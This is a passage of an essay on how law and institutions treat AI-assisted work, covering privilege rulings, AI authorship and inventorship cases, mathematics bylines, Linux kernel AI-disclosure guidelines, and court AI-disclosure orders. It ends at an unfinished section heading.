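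*Tate Group* is the clearest departure from *Heppner*. Foley & Lardner (2026) reported that the judge privately read the executive's ChatGPT conversations, then decided that a non-lawyer's exchanges can qualify as work product under Texas rules if they were prepared in anticipation of litigation. But the executive still had to identify every document from the other side that he had put into ChatGPT, according to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026). The ruling left open whether he had breached a protective order, which restricts how people may use an opponent's confidential documents.

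These are all trial-court rulings, which judges elsewhere do not have to follow. So far, self-represented people have generally been able to claim protection for their own use of AI. People with lawyers run a greater risk when they use a chatbot without asking their lawyers first.

Expert witnesses have less protection, because the other side is entitled to examine how they reached their opinions. In May 2026 a Connecticut court considered whether an environmental group suing Shell had to disclose prompts used to select documents for its expert. The group said no prompts existed, but the expert's assistant had mentioned some. According to Charlotin, the court ordered the group either to disclose the prompts or to search for them and certify that there were none. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported a ruling that such prompts are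 part of the basis for an expert's opinions, in a case where nobody had kept a complete record of them. That reasoning would seem to cover an ordinary keyword search too, so it does not depend on classing AI as anything special.

### When an agent opens the files

Chatbot users choose what to paste or upload, but an AI agent can read files itself. *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided on December 2, 2026, raised the new question of whether giving an agent access to files counts as submitting them to AI. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes how Alan Tillman, defending himself in a trademark case, gave OpenAI's Codex program access to Airbnb's confidential files on his computer. A protective order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting such files to AI. Tillman argued that he had never uploaded anything, because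 the files stayed on his drive.

The magistrate judge held that giving the program access counted as submission, and Tillman conceded that it had reviewed an expert's report. This fits the usual design of such agents, in which the model runs on the provider's servers and a file's text has to be sent there to be read, even if the file itself never moves. A conventional word processor can open the same file without sending it anywhere.

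The judge was interpreting a protective order and did not rule on privilege. But a client who gives an agent access to a folder of legal correspondence could face a similar argument about privilege, even over letters the client never meant the agent to open.

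## Who counts as the author

Whether a computer is only a tool also affects who owns its output and who gets the credit. In the annual report for 1965, the US Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, asked whether a work made with a computer was basically a person's, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had itself conceived and executed the elements of authorship, such as literary or musical expression. The Register assumed that the author must be either a person or a machine, but the Copyright Office now holds that much of what generative AI produces has no author.

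### "An inert instrument"

Computers raised enough questions about copyright by 1974 that Congress set up a body to examine them, the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). In its 1978 *Final Report*, the commission concluded that computers contribute no authorship. It regarded a computer as "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, which does only what people direct it to do. It set aside machines that might create works independently, citing a letter from John McCarthy, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, for the view that this prospect was too speculative to consider.

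They thought the author was obviously whoever used the computer. The program's author had no claim to the result, just as a novelist does not become the author of a translation. By the same reasoning, OpenAI is not the author of a brief that a lawyer produces with ChatGPT.

This answer depends on the premise that computers do only what people direct. If the lawyer's only direction was a one-line request, using the computer is a weak reason to call the lawyer the author of the resulting 3,000 words. Copyright officials faced a version of this problem in the 1970s with computer music, because a program could select the notes. According to a footnote in CONTU's report, they registered such a piece only if the applicant had exercised enough control over its production to count as its author.

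### The camera comparison

The comparison with a camera goes back to *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1884. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a lithography company sold copies of the picture. The company argued that a photograph has no author because a machine merely records what is in front of it. The Court disagreed, finding that the picture owed its origin to Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light.

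People who make images with AI say they are in Sarony's position. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Jason Allen, whose AI-generated picture won an award at a state fair, made this comparison in court in August 2025. The comparison has some force, because a tourist who taps a phone screen normally owns the copyright in the snapshot, even though software sets the focus, exposure and color. Allen put in far more work than the tourist does.

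A tourist photographing a cathedral makes few choices, but they determine what the picture shows. Standing a step to the left changes which part of the cathedral is visible. Someone who types "a cathedral at sunset" into an image generator chooses the subject, while the software supplies a particular cathedral, the viewpoint and the position of every shadow. The software is more like a camera when people give it their own drawing and ask it to clean up the lines.

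### Thaler: can the machine be the author?

In 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author.

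Judge Millett reached this result by reasoning that the Act as a whole presupposes that an author is a person. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a widow or children can inherit certain rights, and joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. These provisions make little sense for software, and wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. She did not make any one of these attributes essential to authorship, since an author can be childless, and married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights.

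Thaler replied that companies can be authors. They can in a limited sense, because the law treats an employer as the author of what its employees create at work. But that rule applies only to works that qualify for copyright, and his picture did not.

Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The judges did not consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office, where he had insisted that the machine worked autonomously. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on March 2, 2026, without giving reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). It could still take up human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*). Thaler's case therefore established that the machine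 was not the author but left open whether its user could be.

### Allen: can the user be the author?

In 2022, Allen used Midjourney, an image generator, to make his prize-winning picture. He applied to register it as his own work without mentioning AI, and the Copyright Office found out from press coverage. Allen then explained that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, receiving four candidate images each time, and had retouched the image he chose in Photoshop and enlarged it. He would not show the Office the prompts.

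The Office offered to register Allen's retouching if he excluded the underlying Midjourney image, but he declined. According to the law firm McBrayer, the Office rejected the application three times before Allen sued in September 2024.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains why giving Midjourney 624 prompts was not enough to make Allen the author of the resulting picture. Copyright protects expression, the particular form an author gives to an idea, but not the idea itself. In the Office's view, Allen supplied ideas about the subject, tone, colors and composition, and Midjourney determined how the picture expressed them. The working test is therefore whether a person controlled the expressive elements, regardless of how hard they worked.

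The Office supports this with older cases about people who commission work from others:

- A woman described her company's needs to programmers but took no part in writing the code. She was not an author of the program.
- A builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. He was not an author either.
- A man assembled a series of maps and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them. He could be the author, because the printer did not change the substance of what he had expressed.

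These comparisons treat a Midjourney user as someone who has delegated the work, even though the law regards the software as a tool. A programmer who writes a program commissioned by a client is its author, but there is no programmer or artist in that role when Allen "commissions" a picture from Midjourney. The user is not the author because the software did the expressive work, and the software cannot be the author either because it is not human.

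The Office also emphasizes that users cannot predict Midjourney's output, since it depends partly on training data and on the random noise the software starts from. This argument is weaker than the argument that the software fills in details the user never considered. As with text, making the output repeatable would not mean that the user had decided its details. Chance does not rule out authorship either. A painter who flings paint at a canvas is still the author of the painting, even though the painter cannot predict every splash.

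Allen could respond that he considered them afterward, when he rejected hundreds of images and kept one, much as a photographer may take hundreds of frames and publish one. But the photographer also made each frame, and choosing one painting out of hundreds does not make a collector its painter. The Office therefore argues that Allen cannot adopt expression he did not author.

The case was still pending on May 28, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A ruling against Allen would not prevent people from registering works made partly with AI. In a January 2025 report on AI and copyrightability, the Copyright Office counted hundreds of such registrations, and by the following January there were thousands. Applicants must exclude AI-generated material from their claim if the amount is more than trivial, as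 they would a sample in a song, but a brief description of it is enough.

### The control test applied to the five briefs

Applied to the five versions of the legal brief, the Office's reasoning suggests the following results.

| The brief | What the lawyer is probably the author of |
|---|---|
| Typed with spell check | All the original wording |
| Grammar corrected by AI | Practically all of it, since the corrections are trivial |
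| One paragraph rewritten by AI | Everything outside that paragraph, and any of the lawyer's own wording that survives inside it |
| Whole brief drafted from a prompt | Any wording from the prompt that reappears in the draft, and later edits that are creative enough |
| Researched, drafted and filed by an AI agent | Nothing, unless somebody edits the draft |

The test is applied to each part of a document, not to the lawyer's overall share. In the third brief, the lawyer loses authorship of at most 200 of the 3,000 words, because only one paragraph was rewritten. The fourth brief is the hardest to judge because prompts vary so much. A long prompt that states the point of every paragraph still supplies only ideas if the model chooses the wording. If the prompt contains finished passages and the model only puts them in the order the lawyer specified, the lawyer is more like the man with the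 maps.

Few lawyers need to enforce the copyright in a brief. The authorship test matters more to a software company that has agents write its code. Competitors who obtain code that no person wrote may be free to copy it, unless a contract or trade-secret law prevents them.

### Inventors

Thaler had already lost a similar patent case, *Thaler v. Vidal*, which JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* mentions. An inventor, like an author, must be human, but patent law requires a different human contribution. The inventor must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working thing.

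An idea that copyright does not protect can therefore be the whole basis of a patent. Suppose a chemist works out a new compound and asks a chatbot to write the description. The chemist is the inventor of the compound, though perhaps not the author of the text. If the chemist instead asks for a molecule that blocks a certain protein and the model supplies the structure, the chemist has only stated the problem. Under the ordinary test for inventorship, it would be hard to show that the chemist conceived the molecule, and the model cannot be its inventor.

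### Why journals do not accept AI as an author

Copyright does not cover facts or ideas, so it does not determine who deserves credit for a discovery. Academic publishers have their own rules, and most follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes the committee's reasoning in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026): AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

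The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, has stricter criteria. It requires each author to be an identifiable human being who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the published work. The mathematician Michael Harris reproduces these criteria in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

These rules would exclude a model even if it supplied every idea in the paper. But the ACM's criteria can exclude the user too. Someone who types one prompt, then checks and submits the resulting proof, is human and can take responsibility, but may not have contributed enough, in which case the paper would have no eligible author.

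Fortnow's thought experiment leads to nearly the same conclusion. A researcher and a student write a paper together by email, with apparently equal effort. The researcher then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its answers. Fortnow thinks the student should come off the author list. But removing the student does not increase the researcher's own contribution, and Fortnow thinks it would feel strange for the researcher to publish as sole author.

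Philosophers of art reach similar conclusions with a different argument. Sun and Gualeni describe two conventional conditions for authorship: an author must deliberately produce certain aesthetic effects and must take part voluntarily. They conclude that language models meet neither. Yet by February 2023, more than 200 e-books in Amazon's Kindle store listed ChatGPT as an author or co-author. One seller had used it to make a 119-page novella in less than a day. Removing ChatGPT's name from the cover would correct one mistake, but it would not show that the seller had deliberately produced the novella's effects.

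Bjerre (2026) argues for a more generous view in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, defining an author as the person who can answer for a text. Bjerre was responding to a Danish dispute. The entrepreneur Martin Thorborg had used AI while writing his autobiography, and Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, concluded that he had not written the book himself. By Bjerre's definition, Thorborg could still be the author.

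Stampe and Bjerre could both be right, because people can answer for words they did not write, as politicians do for their speeches. But answerability alone is a poor definition of authorship. It would make a law partner the author of every brief the firm's juniors draft, and a student who bought an essay could become its author by learning to defend it.

### The dispute in mathematics

Mathematicians now face the question of authorship in practice, since AI proved several major results in 2026 and a proof can be correct no matter who or what produced it. In May, OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points and listed "OpenAI" as the only author. Sebastien Bubeck, who works there, told Fortnow's blog that the whole company achieved the result and that nobody should single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof.

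Fortnow accepted this for that paper and compared it to the paper that verified the Higgs boson. The Higgs paper's author line reads "ATLAS Collaboration", but nearly three thousand people are also listed at the end. Fortnow wanted OpenAI to list its contributors too, with someone to handle legal matters. Shortly afterward, Anthropic announced its own disproof of the conjecture, and a reader of Computational Complexity remarked that "Claude" was now an author.

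A later announcement gave more prominence to a person. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, "working with Claude".

Thousands of mathematicians reject naming AI as an author. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. One of its concerns is that models draw on published mathematics and often fail to cite it, so a byline such as "Claude" could hide the people whose ideas made the proof possible. Fortnow would not list those people as authors, because researchers normally cite earlier work instead. That is reasonable, but someone must find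 out which work the model used, and the Leiden Declaration asks authors to try to do so.

In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company argues that putting a person's name to a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about. It therefore credits the arguments to its system. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

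Harris, who helped write the declaration, replied in Silicon Reckoner that OpenAI would have to identify human authors to publish any of these results in an ACM journal. He also quoted another of the declaration's authors, who called it clever and "extremely political" of OpenAI to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. In *Mathematics is not rational really*, also in Silicon Reckoner, Harris argues that deciding who counts as an author is always political, and he reads the declaration that way too.

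OpenAI has the better argument about accuracy, because calling someone the author of a proof they did not devise would mislead readers. But it doesn't follow that the system is an author. A paper could state that a model generated the proof and name the people who chose the problem, checked the argument and wrote it up, without calling any of them its author. The drawback is that universities hire and promote people largely on the papers they have authored, so mathematicians have a practical reason to care about the byline.

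A commenter on Harris's newsletter proposed that credit for a paper's merits should go to whoever takes the blame for its faults, since blaming software changes nothing. This favors naming the company over the model, at least while the company runs the research itself. Fortnow thinks that once a company releases a model to the public, the model becomes a tool, and a mathematician who solves a problem with it, even with a single prompt, need not add the company as a co-author. This explains why the company should not get credit for everything its customers do, but not how one prompt makes the customer an author.

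A corporate byline does not settle disputes between people over credit, either. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that mathematicians were soon arguing about who deserved the credit. If a company's agents ever relied on a crucial idea from outsiders, a byline naming only the company would omit those outsiders.

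*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) treats AI as a tool and proposes giving mathematicians credit only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce. Anything the tools can reproduce is subtracted, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. This could help a hiring committee judge how much a researcher adds, but it is a strange way to decide who wrote a proof. A mathematician who spent a year on a proof would lose the credit if the next model could find it in an afternoon, even though their contribution had not changed.

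Giovanni Mongardi is more pessimistic, arguing in a blog comment quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) that nobody can claim authorship of results in a world where AI proves them. Mongardi says observers could not distinguish between a person who prompted a model with a known question and then learned the answer, and one who bought a finished paper and studied it. The comparison is too harsh about honesty, since a buyer conceals another person's work while a user can openly say what the model did. But it is fair about contribution, because a mathematician who prompts a model, understands its proof and explains it well has done something useful but is not the proof's author.

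## When professionals must say that they used AI

Journals that refuse to list a chatbot as an author often still ask authors to disclose whether they used one to help write the paper. Courts and software projects now ask similar questions about briefs and code. Nearly all of these rules leave out traditional spell check, and most cover documents drafted from a prompt, but they differ on uses in between, such as AI grammar correction and rewriting a paragraph. Some institutions do not require people to say how they produced a document if they take responsibility for it.

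### The Linux dispute

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, submit changes called patches by email, and a maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel decides whether to accept them. In July 2025 one maintainer, Steven Rostedt, reported learning from a news article that AI had written an entire patch Rostedt had received. With that knowledge, Rostedt would have reviewed the patch slightly more thoroughly and caught a very minor mistake.

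Rostedt was replying to David Alan Gilbert (2025), who had proposed a "Generated-by" tag for patches in which an automated tool had produced a substantial part. Kernel patches already carry credit tags, such as "Signed-off-by", with which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The new tag would also cover patches made with Coccinelle, a conventional program that edits code by following a script. If a tool later caused copyright problems or proved bad at one kind of check, developers could use the tag to find the code it had produced. Gilbert also hoped that having to mention AI would discourage people from submitting its output unchecked.

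Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that the kernel already contained plenty of automatically formatted code and generated documentation that nobody had been required to label. Rostedt suggested treating AI as another developer and crediting it whenever a person would deserve credit for the same help. But the existing tag for co-developers requires a "Signed-off-by", and Kees Cook pointed out that a model cannot give one.

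Sasha Levin, who had publicly described using a model to write a patch, doubted that anyone could draw a clear line on disclosure. A program that checks Rust code may suggest a correction. Levin asked whether a developer who uses the correction should credit the program, and whether the answer changes if the program applies it automatically. Autocomplete raises the same difficulty because it can finish a variable's name or write a whole function. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports Rostedt's narrower rule, which would require disclosure if AI creates an algorithm.

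The dispute sharpened in January 2026, when Dave Hansen circulated draft guidelines that, according to their text, contained "fundamentally no new or unique rules". Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), another maintainer, replied on the kernel mailing list that language models were not just another tool, because they let people send complete patches without any expertise. Reviewers' time was already scarce. In memory management, Stoakes's area, maintainers merge patches unless a reviewer objects, so a flood of submissions could let bad code through. Stoakes wanted the guidelines to say that maintainers could reject suspected "AI slop" out of hand, a practice kernel developers normally frown on.

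Torvalds (2026) called this position silly. He wrote that people who send slop will not label it, so the documentation could only be for "good actors". He wanted a "just a tool" statement because he did not want kernel documentation to side with people who predict either disaster or a revolution from AI. Stoakes answered the next day that maintainers needed a text they could cite when rejecting patches, and also feared that press reports of Linux accepting AI patches would attract more of them. After the two talked, Hansen (2026) reported that Stoakes wanted only modest changes.

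Torvalds was right that a disclosure rule cannot stop people who ignore it. But Stoakes mainly wanted maintainers to have the authority to reject patches, which they can use whether or not the sender discloses using AI. Calling AI a tool also doesn't settle whether developers should report it, because they already reported using Coccinelle, which is clearly a tool.

### What Linux developers have to report

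Torvalds merged two documents on AI into the kernel on February 10, 2026, according to the kernel documentation's history log. The first, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, applies when a tool created a "meaningful amount of content" in a patch. It exempts spelling and grammar fixes, the completion of names and common phrases, mechanical renaming, and reformatting.

Developers have to report a new function from a chatbot, a file that a coding assistant generated, even if they cleaned it up by hand, and a translated description of the patch. The same rule covers fixes from checkpatch, a conventional program that checks patches for errors. Disclosure therefore depends on how much a tool contributed, whether or not it uses AI. Developers should say which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few short prompts produced most of the code,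 they should include the prompts.

Maintainers may treat such a patch like any other, give it lower priority or reject it. They may also refuse a detailed review to anyone who cannot explain and defend what they submitted. Stoakes therefore got much of what he asked for, though the document still treats AI as one tool among many.

The second document, *AI Coding Assistants*, first shipped with Linux 7.0 and does single out AI. It called for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model version, but excluded basic tools such as editors and compilers. Only a human could add the "Signed-off-by" tag.

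This tag soon started another argument. Christian Brauner (2026) complained in July that it gave AI companies free advertising and that most people outside the core group of developers did not bother with it. Corbet (2026) recalled that naming the model would let developers trace its code after an unfavorable copyright ruling, or if the model tended to introduce a particular kind of security flaw, but did not know whether either reason would ever prove useful. Jeff Layton wanted to drop the tag. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied, in an exchange that Stoakes quoted, that he did not care about the name and only wanted a signal so that he could review the patch accordingly.

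Boris Burkov (2026) thought people disagreed about the tag partly because nobody had said how much help required it. Burkov listed seven levels of help, from generating a patch with a single prompt to learning something from the AI summary above Google's search results. Burkov used the tag when a large language model (LLM) had written the patch, even after checking every line, but not when a person had written it and a model had helped to explore designs, debug a problem or review the patch. Tagging those cases too would make nearly every patch "LLM-assisted".

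The growth of AI review supports Burkov's worry. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* describes Sashiko, an AI program that comments on patches sent to mailing lists that opt in. If its comments counted as assistance, the tag would appear on a large share of those lists' patches, and reviewers would learn little from it. Under the guidelines, however, developers should mention any tool that found the problem a patch fixes.

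Darrick Wong proposed that the type of disclosure should depend on whether the tool is deterministic, and Stoakes replied with approval. Someone who edits code with a script should include the script, so that others can run it and check that they get the same patch. Running a prompt again does not normally produce the same patch, so someone who uses AI should instead say which parts it helped with. Ryabitsev had been testing a tag for this, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

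On July 22, Corbet proposed a simpler tag, "Assisted-by: LLM", noting that at least one maintainer had been removing the tags before accepting patches. A later development version of *AI Coding Assistants* adopted the simpler tag.

### Fabricated citations and the first court orders

Disclosure rules in American courts began with *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York. In May 2023 the court found that six cases in a filing appeared to be bogus, with bogus quotations. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research. The *New York Times* reported the story on May 27, and within two weeks four federal judges elsewhere had issued orders about AI. Grossman, Grimm and Brown collected the texts of those orders.

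The orders covered different things. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required everyone appearing before him to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose if they had used AI of any kind "in any way". Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required parties to say which generative AI tool they had used for research or drafting, and how. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade, who was worried about business secrets, required lawyers to identify the passages AI had drafted and certify that its use had not revealed confidential information.

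Grossman, Grimm and Brown objected that such orders could cover Grammarly and ordinary research databases, and they also argued that the orders were redundant. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a filing already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who files a chatbot's cases without looking them up has broken that rule. They also thought the orders would discourage the use of helpful technology and might reveal lawyers' strategy. But they saw no problem with asking people without lawyers to disclose AI help, since some jurisdictions already require disclosure when a lawyer secretly helps such a person write a filing.

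Requiring lawyers to certify that a human has checked a brief is redundant, because they already promise this when they sign it under Rule 11. Requiring them to disclose AI use is not redundant, because the signature does not show whether AI was involved. A judge who has a good use for that information has to ask for it.

As predicted, AI has entered ordinary office software, which has also made the orders harder to follow. In late 2025 the lawyer David Bernstein admitted that a filing he had written for the Green Building Initiative contained two fabricated citations. He told the court that he had not intended to use Microsoft Copilot to research case law. A lawyer can evidently end up with AI-generated citations without meaning to, and might then sincerely certify that they did not use AI for research.

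### The orders of 2026

By November 2025, hundreds of state and federal judges had issued orders or guidance on AI, according to National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). In Oklahoma, the chambers of Judge Scott L. Palk require parties to disclose and name any generative AI tool they used to prepare a document. A federal judge in Jacksonville, Florida, requires a certificate in every filing. Under that order, *In re: Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the filer certifies either that no generative AI was involved or that a human reviewed any language the AI drafted, "even if later edited by a human".

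The Florida order is easier to follow than many others because it does not require lawyers to name the program they used or identify the sentences it wrote. But its two options differ in scope. In the first, the filer states that they used no generative AI in "drafting and preparation", whereas the second covers only drafting. A lawyer who used a chatbot to find cases but wrote every word personally cannot sign the first, and the second hardly describes that work.

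Michelle Yeary, who surveyed these orders for a blog about drug and medical-device litigation, found that some judges ban AI. One standing order from the Northern District of Ohio forbids using it to prepare any filing, except for information from legal and internet search engines. Judge Newman's order, in the Southern District of Ohio, also exempts Microsoft's office products. That exception presumably protected people who typed their briefs in Word, but Word now includes Copilot. Read literally, the order would let a lawyer generate a whole brief in Word but not in ChatGPT.

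Another judge in Yeary's survey, Matthew Kacsmaryk of Texas, objects that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law, while the people who program AI do not. This is a reason to distrust AI as a substitute for a lawyer, but it matters little when a lawyer uses AI as an instrument, because the programmers who wrote Word did not swear an oath either.

*No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discusses a challenge to one such rule. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, the plaintiff asked Judge Nina Wang of Colorado to withdraw a standing order that required every filing to include a statement about AI, signed by everyone who had helped draft the filing. He argued, among other things, that the order violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and that it intruded on his work product. Judge Wang rejected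 his arguments as without merit in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy agreed, pointing out that courts routinely make people state a brief's word count or who paid for it. In that court's view, judges may require disclosure of AI use, but the ruling does not settle whether they should.

### New York's decision not to require disclosure

New York's state courts decided that lawyers and parties should not have to disclose their use of AI. In a December 2025 report, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026), an advisory committee concluded that the best protection against fabricated citations was the promise a lawyer already makes by signing a document. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) adopted this view in a new Part 161 of the court rules, effective June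 1. The order's rationale is that lawyers and parties have the same duties whether or not they use AI. A model rule attached to the order states that signing a document certifies that it contains no fabricated material.

The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. That definition would cause many arguments in a disclosure rule over whether search engines and grammar checkers count. It does little harm in New York, because a lawyer who files a fake case faces consequences whether or not the software that produced it counts as AI.

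Lawyers in New York may still have to disclose AI use. Part 161 lets each judge adopt a separate AI rule and only encourages those who want one to use the model rule. NYSBA's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), a state bar association notice, reminds lawyers of this. They still have to check the individual judge's requirements before filing.

### Journals, newsrooms and the EU

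Scientific publishers tend to require authors to disclose text generated by AI, but not editing done with it. As of 2025, *Nature* asked authors to document their use of language models, normally in the methods section, unless they had used AI only for copy editing. Its definition of copy editing included changes to wording for readability and style but excluded "generative editorial work". Under this policy, correcting grammar clearly doesn't require disclosure, while drafting from a prompt does. Whether a rewritten paragraph requires it depends on whether the model only smoothed the sentences or added a point.

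*Wired* magazine's 2023 newsroom policy was stricter. The magazine would not publish text that AI had written or edited unless AI was the subject of the story, in which case it would disclose the use. The editors considered using AI to shorten articles and decided against it, because choosing what to cut requires judgment about what matters. That is a good reason to treat cutting as more than standard editing, but it would not justify banning AI from correcting commas.

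The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that computers can detect it as artificial. They do not have to mark it when the system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or when it does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. Either condition is enough, so a grammar correction could be exempt as standard editing even if it reversed a sentence's meaning, as some corrections did in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment.

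Article 50 also covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Publishers must disclose that AI generated the text unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. As in New York's courts, taking responsibility replaces the duty to disclose. A newspaper could therefore print an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor had reviewed it and the paper took responsibility for it.

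### The rules applied to the five briefs

The table shows how these rules would apply to the five versions of the brief if the brief were the kind of work each rule covers, such as a patch or an article, assuming that the grammar corrector uses generative AI.

| Rule | Typed with spell check | Grammar corrected by AI | One paragraph rewritten | Drafted from a prompt | Produced by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
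| Linux guidelines | No report | No report | Probably report | Report | Report; a person must sign off |
| Judge Palk | No report | Report | Report | Report | Report |
| Florida standing order | Certify no AI | Certify human review | Certify human review | Certify human review | Certify human review |
| Northern Ohio ban | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| New York's Part 161 | No report | No report | No report | No report | No report |
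| *Nature* (2025) | No report | No report | Depends on what changed | Report | Report |
| *Wired* (2023) | Allowed | Probably banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| EU marking rule | No mark | No mark | Depends on what changed | Mark | Mark |

The rules differ most over grammar correction. Linux, *Nature* and the EU exempt it because of what the software does to the text, while Judge Palk's order covers it because of the type of software. Most of the rules treat the last two briefs the same way, because they depend on who produced the words, not who decided to send them.

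### What readers can do with the information

The best argument for disclosure is that it helps readers decide how carefully to check the work. Rostedt would have read the patch more closely had he known AI was used, and Kroah-Hartman uses the tag to decide how to review a patch. Polish is also no longer a sign of effort, and disclosure can partly make up for that.

This argument is stronger for Linux than for courts. A maintainer gets more patches than they have time to review, and can put a generated one at the back of the queue or ask its author for more tests. A judge has to decide a motion whether or not AI helped write it. Someone in the judge's chambers can look up each cited case, and should do so even when a brief is labeled as free of AI, because lawyers who break the disclosure rule are probably less careful about citations. Disclosure may be more useful inside the law firm. A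 partner who knows that a junior lawyer wrote the facts and a chatbot supplied the authorities can concentrate on checking the authorities.

Incomplete disclosure can also mislead readers. Suppose AI helped to write 60 of 100 patches, and contributors disclose this for only half of those 60. The maintainer then sees 70 unlabeled patches, 30 of which (43%) AI helped to write. The labels still identify 30 patches for closer review, but it would be a mistake to be less careful than usual with the rest.

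### The penalty for honesty

*The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were consistently trusted less than those who said nothing. The experiments covered various roles, including professors, analysts and managers. The loss of trust was smaller among people with favorable views of technology, but it persisted even among them, and also when disclosure was compulsory. However, people lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use.

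Some loss of trust could be appropriate, since disclosure is meant to make readers check more carefully. The experiments show that trust fell, but not that it fell further than the quality of the work justified. A penalty is clearly unfair when two lawyers used AI in the same way and only the one who disclosed it suffers. An honest professional therefore has an incentive to keep quiet, unless the risk of exposure is high.

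In court, opponents may exploit a lawyer's disclosure of AI use. Yeary advises lawyers to read their opponents' AI certificates closely because these provide "a roadmap to challenge opposing counsel's filings". A lawyer who discloses using a grammar checker could face a motion about it. Exempting trivial uses, as the Linux guidelines do, would remove some of this risk.

### Rules that are hard to enforce

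Torvalds's objection to relying on documentation also applies to courts, because readers usually cannot tell whether AI wrote something. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026), a New York judge's guide for judges and lawyers, lists warning signs such as polished reasoning that never engages with the facts. But Lebovits cautions that these signs are not proof, that detection software is notoriously inaccurate and that a skilled user can remove the traces. Draft histories, data stored in the Word file and records of prompts are better evidence because they show how someone made the document, but judges rarely see them unless there is already a dispute.

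Courts do not always punish the violations they find. In *Allen v. Amazon*, a Texas case from December 2025, a plaintiff representing himself did not deny using AI without making the disclosure that a local rule required. The judge declined to sanction him, according to the *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025).

Unenforceable rules can still have some effect. Corbet found that many people who failed to disclose AI use in kernel contributions did not know the rule, and people like that can learn it. Disclosure rules also make silence a breach, or even a lie, which makes it easier to act when the truth comes out. Kroah-Hartman said that if he asked contributors about AI and they lied, "that's on them". This benefit is clearest in the Florida order, because every filer has to state whether they used AI.

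### What the rule is for

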